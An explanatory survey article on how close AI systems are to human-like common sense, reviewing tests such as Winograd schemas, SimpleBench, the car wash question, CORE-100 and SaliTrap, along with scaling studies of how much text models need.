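# How soon AI systems might gain human-like common sense through more data and wider access to the world

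## What is common sense, and what would count as an AI system having it?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and practical matters that almost all adults share, and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. In an example from the magazine Nautilus, a five-year-old can work out that a glass rolled off a table will fall and break. Researchers have tried to give machines this kind of knowledge since the 1950s. They still disagree about how close they are and whether more text, more video or a robot body would help.

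Understanding the falling glass takes physical, social and practical knowledge. Physical common sense covers the fall and the breakage. Social common sense covers the embarrassment of the guest who dropped the glass and the host's pretending not to mind. Practical common sense covers fetching a broom and keeping the barefoot child out of the room. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) divide common sense more finely into physical, temporal, quantitative, biological, social, normative and cultural knowledge. They offer the list as a working aid for designing tests and do not claim that the categories are mutually exclusive. Their cultural category includes recognizing celebrities, which stretches the term "common sense" because many sensible adults couldn't do it.

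*Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes two older definitions of common sense. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades writing everyday facts into a database, defined it as the knowledge an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. The definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, is more demanding because it concerns how knowledge is used. He said a program has common sense if it automatically draws a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it knows and what it is told. A forecaster using Lenat's definition can count the facts a system gets right when asked, but one using McCarthy's has to find out how often the system uses the right fact when nothing in the situation points to it, as when a person deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash remembers that the car has to come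 too.

Results from Kachaev and colleagues suggest that an AI system can have knowledge it fails to use. They studied vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers made by training a model that can answer questions about pictures further on robot data. When such a robot fails at a chore, the cause may be faulty perception, missing knowledge or poor control of the arm. To make the cause easier to identify, the researchers turned 1,720 two-choice questions, on matters such as counting, emotions and traffic signs, into short simulated episodes in which the arm answers by placing a cube on one of two pictures. The seven robot models did well on simple concepts, but on richer ones they fell further behind the picture-and-text models they were built from. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from each layer of a robot model's internal activity.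 The answer was easier to read in the middle layers than in the upper ones, and sometimes a classifier could read it even when the arm put the cube in the wrong place. This does not prove that the robot could have used the answer. The test is also lenient by McCarthy's standard, because the instruction specifies which question to answer.

### Scoring common sense by agreement

Most tests of common sense come with an answer key. *mSCoRe* (2025), a multilingual test, is typical in requiring that the correct answer be apparent to most people from everyday experience. But it is unclear who "most people" are. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that the usual definition of common sense, what all sensible people know, is circular, because we call people sensible for having common sense.

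Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used people's opinions instead of an answer key. They took ratings that 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, had given to 4,407 short English statements through an online marketplace for paid tasks. The statements came from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two databases built for AI research and online participants, and they range from "A ball is round" to "The miracles of earth are the laws of heaven". Each person saw 50 statements at random, so about 23 people rated each one. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

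The scoring works as follows. The majority answer to a statement is the one that at least half of its raters gave. A person's consensus score *C* is the share of statements on which his or her own opinion matches the majority, and the awareness score *A* is the share on which he or she correctly predicts the majority. The overall score, which the researchers call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

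*M* = √(*C* × *A*)

Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts the majority view on 45 has *C* = 0.80 and *A* = 0.90, so *M* is about 85%. The median participant scored 79.4%. The measure includes both agreement and prediction because people who deal with one another need shared knowledge and also need to know that the others share it.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked 35 language models (programs that generate text) the same two questions, and compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, beside results on OpenBookQA, a conventional multiple-choice test of simple facts with an answer key.

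| Respondent | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 79.4 (median) | 91.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 96.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 63.4 |

GPT-4o beats people on the test with an answer key but ranks below two thirds of them in the poll. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two scores across the 22 models that have both.

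The low scores in the poll are less worrying than the headline suggests. GPT-5 was better at predicting the majority opinion than at sharing it, so part of its deficit comes from disagreeing with statements it correctly identified as popular. Aphorisms and campaign emails supply 1,377 of the 4,407 statements, and disagreeing with a campaign email doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of the physical world. Almost all the models scored higher on statements of fact and statements about the physical world. The researchers also told GPT-5 to leave out any reasoning, so its result measures quick answers. The participants had a small advantage because their own votes helped to make the majority, but counting each model's vote as well raised GPT-5 only to 77.0% and hardly changed the ranking. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

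The more lasting result is that people themselves disagree about what is common sense. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so the "correct" answer would have been reversed if two of them had changed their minds. To measure this disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues gave each statement a score, which is high when raters nearly all agree and know that they do. They randomly split the participants into halves and scored every statement separately in each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would answer "yes". The scores from the best of these populations correlated with those from the real one at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13.

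Earlier work on the same ratings suggests the same conclusion. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes a search for groups of people who agree on every claim in some set. Most such groups are small or agree on only a few claims. Mark Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

"Human-level common sense" is therefore a less definite target than it sounds. The phrase is clear enough for basic physical facts, since nearly everybody knows that a dropped glass falls, and a system that is right nine times in ten is well below that level. On broader social and practical beliefs, people's scores vary, so anyone claiming that a system has reached the human level has to specify which people and which point in their range of scores. A human baseline (the score that a sample of people reached on a test) applies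 only to that sample and that test, and so does the gap (the difference between people and AI systems on a stated measure).

### What training consists of

A language model reads text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts successive tokens in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody enters the fact that glasses break, but developers hope the model will pick it up by learning to predict sentences about falling glasses well enough. Later, much smaller stages train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

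A learning curve plots how models' scores change as developers increase the amount of training text, the number of parameters or both. Nguyen and colleagues found that, among 23 models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 8.6 percentage points in commonsensicality (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). Taken at face value, that slope means a model scoring 71% would reach the level of the median person with ten times as many parameters. But larger models did not always score higher. LLaMA-2 scored 75.0% with 7 billion parameters and 46.5% with 13 billion, while Flan-T5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion, scored 80.4%. The researchers suspect that differences in training data explain these results.

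A multimodal model trains on images, sound or video as well as text. A system with embodiment has a body, real or simulated, through which it senses and acts. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AI" for the study of systems that perceive physical surroundings, reason about them and act in them. Some researchers define embodiment more strictly. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that most technology has a physical form, and that embodiment in the full sense requires the body to be the basis of the system's experience. By that definition, a model that had learned almost everything from text would hardly qualify just because it was attached to a robot arm.

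### Five world scopes

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) arranged these kinds of access into five ordered stages, which they called world scopes and proposed as a path for research. They were writing about how machines could learn language, but what they found missing from text is largely common sense, the things that speakers assume and leave unsaid.

The path starts from a corpus, a limited collection of texts such as the Penn Treebank, in which linguists had marked the grammar of each sentence. Models could learn from it which words behave alike. The internet widened the scope toward everything people have ever written, and models extracted more meaning from it than many researchers had thought word statistics could yield. But Bisk and colleagues saw diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models with between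 1.5 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of one another, below 68%. A model with 175 billion gained 8 points but still got about a quarter of the test wrong. These results date from 2020, so the claim of diminishing returns should be checked against later models.

Their reason for moving on to perception, which does not depend on those figures, is that writers leave out what every reader can see. Because of this omission, known as reporting bias, the most ordinary facts may be the worst documented. A system that watched many hours of daily life would be less affected by this bias, and might be able to judge whether a particular car will fit through a particular tunnel. Bisk and colleagues expected the same system to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything and cannot try.

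Embodiment is meant to let a system try things for itself. Bisk and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From text, a model may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. Pictures show something of how the objects deform, but may mislead the model about the force involved, since people treat baseballs so roughly. A system that has handled all three can recognize that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have a peel, squash and can be eaten. Bisk and colleagues also cite evidence that children have trouble applying what they learn from books and touchscreens to solid objects.

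Social interaction comes last because people use words to affect one another. Someone who reads "BULL" on the fence of a large field infers that a dangerous animal lives on the other side by considering why anybody would paint the word there. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" on others learns from their reactions what effect the phrase has. A system that learns only from a fixed collection of recordings has access to other people's experiments of this kind but can't run its own.

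Bisk and colleagues set conditions for reaching their scopes. A system has not reached perception if it can do its task without perceiving. It has not reached embodiment if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, which rules out many simulated houses as settings. It reaches the social scope only if its goals require cooperation with a human being. These conditions are stricter and more useful than the example questions, because once the frisbee question has been published, a later model may answer it from text.

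Bisk and colleagues proposed the five scopes but ran no experiments to test whether each is necessary for common sense or how much each would add. Anyone predicting when AI systems will have common sense has to estimate both, and forecasters do this in four ways.

- They extend test scores over time, on the assumption that the gap on a given test will go on closing at its recent rate.
- They extend learning curves over data or model size, and calculate how much more of either would bring the score up to the human baseline.
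- They compare a model's training data with a person's experience, to see how much the model lacks and of what kind.
- They ask people, usually researchers or practised forecasters, for their judgement.

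## How large is the gap now, and how fast has it been closing?

A forecaster can extrapolate test scores by plotting the best score on a test against the date, fitting a line and finding when it reaches the human baseline. Two tests of common sense have long enough records for this. Language models solved the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019, and the best models appear to have passed the human baseline on SimpleBench in September 2026. A question about a car wash, which spread online in February 2026, led researchers to examine more closely what a correct answer shows.

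### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. This is the best-known pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2010 using such pairs to test whether a machine understands language. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an earlier example.

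Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) give the history of the test in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, developed it with Levesque. The designers tried to exclude sentence pairs that a program could settle by word association. For example, the rules exclude a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearer noun" does no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The designers expected people to get nearly everything right.

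In 2016, four teams entered the Winograd Schema Challenge at a large AI conference. None did much better than chance, and the best scored 58%. In June 2018, Trinh and Le reached 63.7% on the original 273 sentences. The contest had used different questions, but a straight line through the two results would have reached 90% in about 2027. Kocijan reached 72.5% in May 2019 with a pretrained language model, and that November Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% by training such a model further on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. The projection was wrong because developers changed their method, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier scores.

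Several people had warned the designers that a program might solve the schemas without having common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would use "brute-force techniques" on one narrow kind of puzzle. Ed Hovy, another researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did his work. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the critics were right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning.

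Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the designers had tried to keep statistical clues out of the sentences, but a large enough body of text turned out to contain the statistics needed to interpret the pronouns. She granted that those statistics reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", but she thought the systems clearly lacked common sense.

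Before 2019 the designers believed that only a system with common sense could pass their test. When systems passed, they blamed the test, so it is fair to ask whether they changed their standard because systems had met it. They reply that the same systems failed at other things any sensible adult can do. That was a good argument about the models of 2019, but it needs new examples of failure for each later generation.

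### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a newer test by Philip of the video channel AI Explained. According to the *SimpleBench* page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the test has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so guessing gives about 17%. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. Some questions concern space, time or social situations, and others are trick questions. Freethink, an online magazine, described models failing to account for objects falling off a plate when nothing holds them in place.

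SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. The table shows successive high scores, the month of each model's release, and the gap to that baseline in percentage points.

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 62.4 | 21.3 |
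| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 76.4 | 7.3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 79.6 | 4.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable (Anthropic) | 81.9 | 1.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 86.6 | −2.9 |

The two scores before the last come from Doroshenko, who follows leaderboards in a newsletter, and SimpleBench also gives the 81.9%. The final row is less secure because it comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, which copied the leaderboard on 8 September and warns that it could not recheck the original. The same copy lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%, almost exactly the human figure.

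The gap halved in the first nine months, and the remaining gap shrank by two thirds in the next five and a half. The record then rose more slowly, by 0.8 points a month between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2.4 a month before that. Extending a straight line through the first two scores in the table would have put the crossing in March 2026, and a line from the first to the third would have put it in February. If Tabbit's copy is right, the crossing came in September, so these forecasts were about half a year too early, a small error compared with the one for Winograd schemas.

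The table also makes progress look smoother than it was, because it lists only record-holders. When Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, the next best model was 14 points behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, a few points below the older GPT-5. A leading model picked at random that month would probably have trailed humans by more than 20 points.

### Nine people and a finish line

The bigger problem is the baseline. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers in all. Even if everyone had the same ability and the answers were independent, chance alone would give the average a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points:

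1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

The true average for people like these could therefore be from about 79% to 88.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the lower figure in February 2026, and no model had reached the upper one by September. Differences between individuals widen the range. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption, since the pages don't give one), the range would be 76% to 91%, and the earliest date a model could have passed the human average would move back to November 2025.

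It is also not obvious that the average human score is the right standard. The nine people tested were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent people in general. According to an early SimpleBench page, from September 2024, people can score over 90%. Tabbit gives the best individual score as 95.4%, but that score is impossible on 25 questions, so that person must have answered a different number. By either of these standards, a gap remains. The margin between Claude Fable 5.1 and the average person is only about six questions out of 213.

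Results from a second laboratory would help, but Epoch AI takes its SimpleBench scores from the official site and does not run the test itself. The prompt, which Epoch AI publishes, includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer", a useful hint on a test full of trick questions.

### The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said he should walk. The question tests common sense as McCarthy used the term, because the right answer depends on a fact the user left unstated, that the car must be there too.

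In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to each model for Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single run, only 11 gave the right answer, which is to drive. When he asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Sonar, a Perplexity model, answered correctly on the single run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

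Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer through an online polling service, and 71.5% said drive. Seven models did better. This weakens the case that the question separates people from machines, though the errors may have different causes. A person tapping one of two buttons has probably not read carefully, while many of the models wrote out their reasons and still got it wrong.

A correct answer can mislead too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may say "drive" because it has noticed where the car is, or because it leans toward driving in general. To tell these apart they took seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect and varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. At each distance *d* they calculated a score:

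*s*(*d*) = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model favors walking. A score of 2.2, for example, corresponds to odds of about nine to one. The control uses the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model understood the problem, its score would fall with distance for the coffee shop but stay flat and negative, favoring driving, for the car wash.

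No model had the flat curve. For all seven, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but sat lower. The need to bring the car shifted the answer somewhat toward driving, but the answer still depended on distance. Six models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, so on the original question alone it would have seemed to be the only model that understood. But its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough to change its answer.

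### Adding and removing the hidden fact

The same ambiguity affects any test that contains only questions with a hidden obstacle, since a model that always assumes an obstacle will get full marks. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions, which they called CORE-100. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, turns an object that is too heavy to carry into one that isn't. The researchers call the difference between two rates selectivity:

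*S* = *p*(cautious choice when the obstacle is there) − *p*(cautious choice when it is not)

A model scores 0 if it always or never makes the cautious choice, and 1 if it is perfectly selective. The table gives results for models as of July 2026.

| Respondent | Cautious, obstacle present | Cautious, obstacle absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
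| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Of the ten models Li and colleagues tested, the best did about as well as the human raters and the other nine did worse. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle, but it reported one in 18% of the cases where there was none.

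Models still did worst on problems like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. Across all ten models, 73% of answers to these problems were correct when the obstacle was present, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of obstacle. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

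### Prompts that help, and where they stop helping

If a model has the relevant fact but doesn't use it, a different prompt might be enough to close the gap. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). When the model received only the question, with the distance set at 100 meters, it gave the right answer, drive, in none of 20 trials. When Jo told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it was right in 17 of 20. Facts about the user and the parked car, without the four steps, raised the score only to 6 of 20. With the steps, the facts and some further background, the model was right in all 20.

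The written answers suggest that the steps worked by getting the model to describe the task correctly. In all 17 correct answers, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones, as getting the person there. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", it predicts the rest of its answer partly from those words.

The improvement did not hold when Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four steps inside the coaching program's real instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in all 100 trials with the steps alone, but with the full instructions it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state its conclusion first. In one trial it answered "walk" and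 then went through all four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there.

Jo's experiments used one question whose answer is always "drive", so they can't show whether the four steps made the model more discerning or just more likely to answer "drive". Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to test three comparable prompts on four models. One of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal had seemed to work on their earlier test of 500 prompts, but on the pairs it didn't improve selectivity and made the model more likely to infer obstacles that weren't there.

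### Knowledge that models have and don't use

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) named the general failure salience bias. A prominent detail, usually a number, leads the model to start calculating before it has checked whether the plan can work. The paper's test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests to do things that are impossible for everyday reasons, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and decline to provide a plan.

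The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. Models tended to score lower on requests that contained more numbers. Some models noticed the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, produced a plan in 86% of the cases where it recognized the trap.

Wu and colleagues then took the models that had failed and asked them about the same everyday facts without the surrounding task. In most cases, the models answered correctly. Missing knowledge is therefore not the main problem here, and more data of the same kind will do little for a model that already has the fact. Training that rewards a model for checking whether a plan can work might do more, and could take effect within one generation of models.

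SaliTrap contains only traps, so a model that treated every request as a trap would do well on it but be tiresome to use. Its graders are also language models, which can introduce errors. When Li and colleagues removed the hidden obstacle but told a grading model what it was supposed to be, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### The newest models

The CORE-100 and SaliTrap results do not cover Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra. Evidence on how later models answer the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash is mostly anecdotal. Opper's *I want to wash my car* polled four models, and three answered "walk", including Claude Opus 4.8. In another Opper session, the same model answered "drive" and explained that the car had to be there, so a single answer from it is very weak evidence. In a further Opper poll, xAI's Grok 4.3 answered "walk", while Claude Fable 5 answered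 "drive" and called the question "a fun little logic trap".

That remark could mean that the model worked out the trap or that it had read about it. Sonar Pro more clearly knew about the test. In another Opper session, it chose to take the car, mentioned "the AI car wash test" and listed the mistakes other models make. Sonar Pro can search the web, so it may have found the answer during the session. Either way, the original question is no longer a good test of common sense.

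### Leaked, tricky and hand-picked questions

Leaks affect the older tests as well. Davis put most of the Winograd schemas on the web, where any later model could have trained on them, though he kept a set of 60 unpublished. SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private so that they don't end up in training text, but testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. Paired scenarios offer some protection, since a model that has memorized "drive" will answer wrongly when the errand is to buy a gift card.

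Tricky wording is harder to deal with. SimpleBench deliberately mixes everyday reasoning with trick questions, which a person can get wrong through carelessness even if they know that unsupported objects fall. A rising score may therefore mean that models have become more wary of tricks, which is useful but isn't quite what most people mean by common sense.

The choice of questions distorts the trend most. SimpleBench was designed to use questions that people found easy and the models of the time found hard. Wu and colleagues went further by having a strong model try each draft. When it avoided the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. They say the result is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

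Suppose, for example, that a model gets 2% of everyday questions wrong. A test writer tries 10,000 such questions on it and keeps the 200 it missed, so the model scores zero on the new test. Its successor gets 1% of the original questions wrong, all of them among those 200, and scores 50%. The test score has risen from 0% to 50%, while accuracy on everyday questions has risen from 98% to 99%. Selecting questions this way exaggerates both the size of the gap and the speed at which it closes. Collecting questions that people get wrong would distort the results in the other direction. The car wash question, which more than a quarter of people missed, might be one of those.

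### Two readings of the record

One interpretation is that AI systems beat every test within a few years. They beat the Winograd schemas nine years after the test was proposed, and SimpleBench after about two. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) takes a similar view of reasoning tests in general, and declares the usual format of text questions with easily graded answers obsolete. The other interpretation is that each new set of trick questions exposes the same weakness, and that developers fix the specific examples without fixing the weakness. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set its SimpleBench record, AI Explained asked whether the cause was a better model or the "downfall of benchmarks".

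The car wash studies support the second reading. Five months after the question went viral, models still did badly on closely related questions, such as the one about the tires. If developers had fixed the underlying problem, models should have improved on those questions as well as the original.

But CORE-100 and SaliTrap test partly different abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the ten models on CORE-100, at the level of the human raters, yet it avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, the third-lowest score. In CORE-100 the model picks one of two possible actions, while in SaliTrap the user wants help with a plan and the model has to tell the user that it can't work. A model can be good at choosing between actions and still fail SaliTrap because it is far too ready to go along with the user's plan.

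Comparing older and newer models on one fixed test avoids some of these problems, and the results are mixed. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. DeepSeek fell from 23.8% for R1 to 14.4% for the later V4 Pro. On CORE-100, the same two DeepSeek models differ by only 0.03 in selectivity, well within the margin of error. Neither test shows the steep rise seen on SimpleBench.

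CORE-100 is probably the best of these tests for judging the present gap. People chose its scenarios before any model had answered them, and its paired scenarios make it possible to detect models that are merely cautious. On this test, in July 2026, one model was level with the human raters and several were a little behind, but most still made mistakes on errands that require bringing something along. CORE-100 has been in use for only a few months, so there is no trend to extrapolate. SimpleBench has two years of scores, but its questions were picked to be hard for earlier models and its human baseline comes from only nine people.

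## How far does more text go?

In 2021, DeepMind researchers used the trend in scores as models grew to estimate how many parameters a language model would need to reach the human baseline on four tests of common sense. Their estimates ranged from 1.4 trillion to more than a billion billion. Later models have passed the human baseline on one of the four tests and come within three points of it on another, mostly through changes other than greater size.

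### What writers leave out

Text carries facts about the physical world indirectly. In one problem from WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style sentences, a traveler relies on a GPS and a map to get home, and gets lost when one of them "got turned off". To make "GPS" more probable than "map", a model needs some trace of the fact that a GPS has a switch and a map doesn't. It can learn this even if nobody has written it down, because complaints about dead batteries and jokes about refolding maps both hint at it, and a model that picks up the pattern predicts such texts better. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites evidence that language models can recover part of the structure of color, which they have never seen, from text alone.

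The weakness of this route is reporting bias, people's habit of leaving obvious things unsaid. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A shopper who asks for bananas doesn't specify yellow ones. In the large text collections the paper examined, writers mentioned color less often for objects with one typical color than for objects that come in several. On nearly all the paper's measures, the colors they did mention also matched reality less well for the one-color objects. A model that only counted words could overestimate how often bananas are green or brown.

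Facts that everybody knows appear in text, but only rarely, so a model may need a great deal of text to learn them.

### Grammar early, common sense late

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much language models learn from more text in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* They compared versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. For each version, they trained small classifiers to extract information from the model's internal activity, such as a word's part of speech or the noun a pronoun refers to. They rescaled the results on each task so that the worst version scored 0 and the best scored 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores.

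About 10 million words of training text were enough for 90% of the improvement in syntax. Scores on tasks about meaning were still rising slightly after 100 million. Scores on the one task that depended on common sense, a set of Winograd-style pronouns, hardly improved before a billion words, then rose between 1 billion and 30 billion. A separate test of grammar, which involves choosing the acceptable sentence from two nearly identical ones, gave similar results. Models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people, and increasing the text to 30 billion words added only 6 points.

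The common-sense curve is the weakest part of this study. It is based on a single task that Zhang and colleagues call noisy, and they couldn't fit a curve at all when they measured the same task by another method. The smaller versions were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the 30-billion-word version was also trained on news and web pages. Nearly all the improvement on the pronoun task came with the step up to that version, so either the quantity of text or its variety could be the cause.

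Some support comes from another experiment in the study, in which the researchers trained each version further on five language-understanding tasks, one of which asks for the likely cause or effect of an event. On most of them the fastest improvement came after a billion words, and almost none showed signs of leveling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected further gains from 10 to 100 times as much text. Developers have since gone well past that. Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, according to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*

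### Six models and a straight line

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the remaining gap in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They gave four multiple-choice tests to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and to five smaller models trained on the same text, the smallest with 44 million parameters. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that each of these tests relies on the reader to supply information the question leaves out.

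- HellaSwag gives the start of an everyday story and four possible continuations. In one, a woman with a bucket is chasing a dog that doesn't want a bath.
- PIQA gives a household task, such as making Halloween lanterns, and two ways of doing it.
- WinoGrande gives a sentence with a blank and two nouns or names that could fill it.
- Social IQa describes a social situation and offers three answers about what someone feels, wants or will do next.

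The models didn't write anything. The researchers calculated how probable each model found each answer, word by word, and took the answer with the highest average:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | question and earlier tokens of the answer)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and dividing by it keeps long answers from being penalized just for their length. The researchers then repeated the test without showing the model the question. A model that needs common sense to choose should do no better than chance without the question. The table gives Gopher's scores as percentages.

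| Test | Guessing | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with question | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 95 |
| PIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 95 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 94 |
| Social IQa | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 84 |

Seeing the question raised Gopher's score on PIQA by only 7 points. Gopher could pick most of the right answers without it because they sounded more plausible by themselves, and larger models were better at this. On HellaSwag, the smallest model scored 25.8% from the answers alone and the largest 57.0%. Rising scores on either test therefore reflect both better use of the question and better guessing from the answers alone, and only the first helps a person asking for advice. WinoGrande and Social IQa are less affected by this problem.

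To forecast the size that would match people, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, *N*:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *N*

The slope *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in parameters. For HellaSwag, the line through the six scores has *a* ≈ −77.9 and *b* ≈ 14.2. Setting the accuracy to 95 gives log₁₀ *N* = (95 + 77.9) / 14.2 ≈ 12.2, or about 1.5 trillion parameters, close to the published 1.4 trillion.

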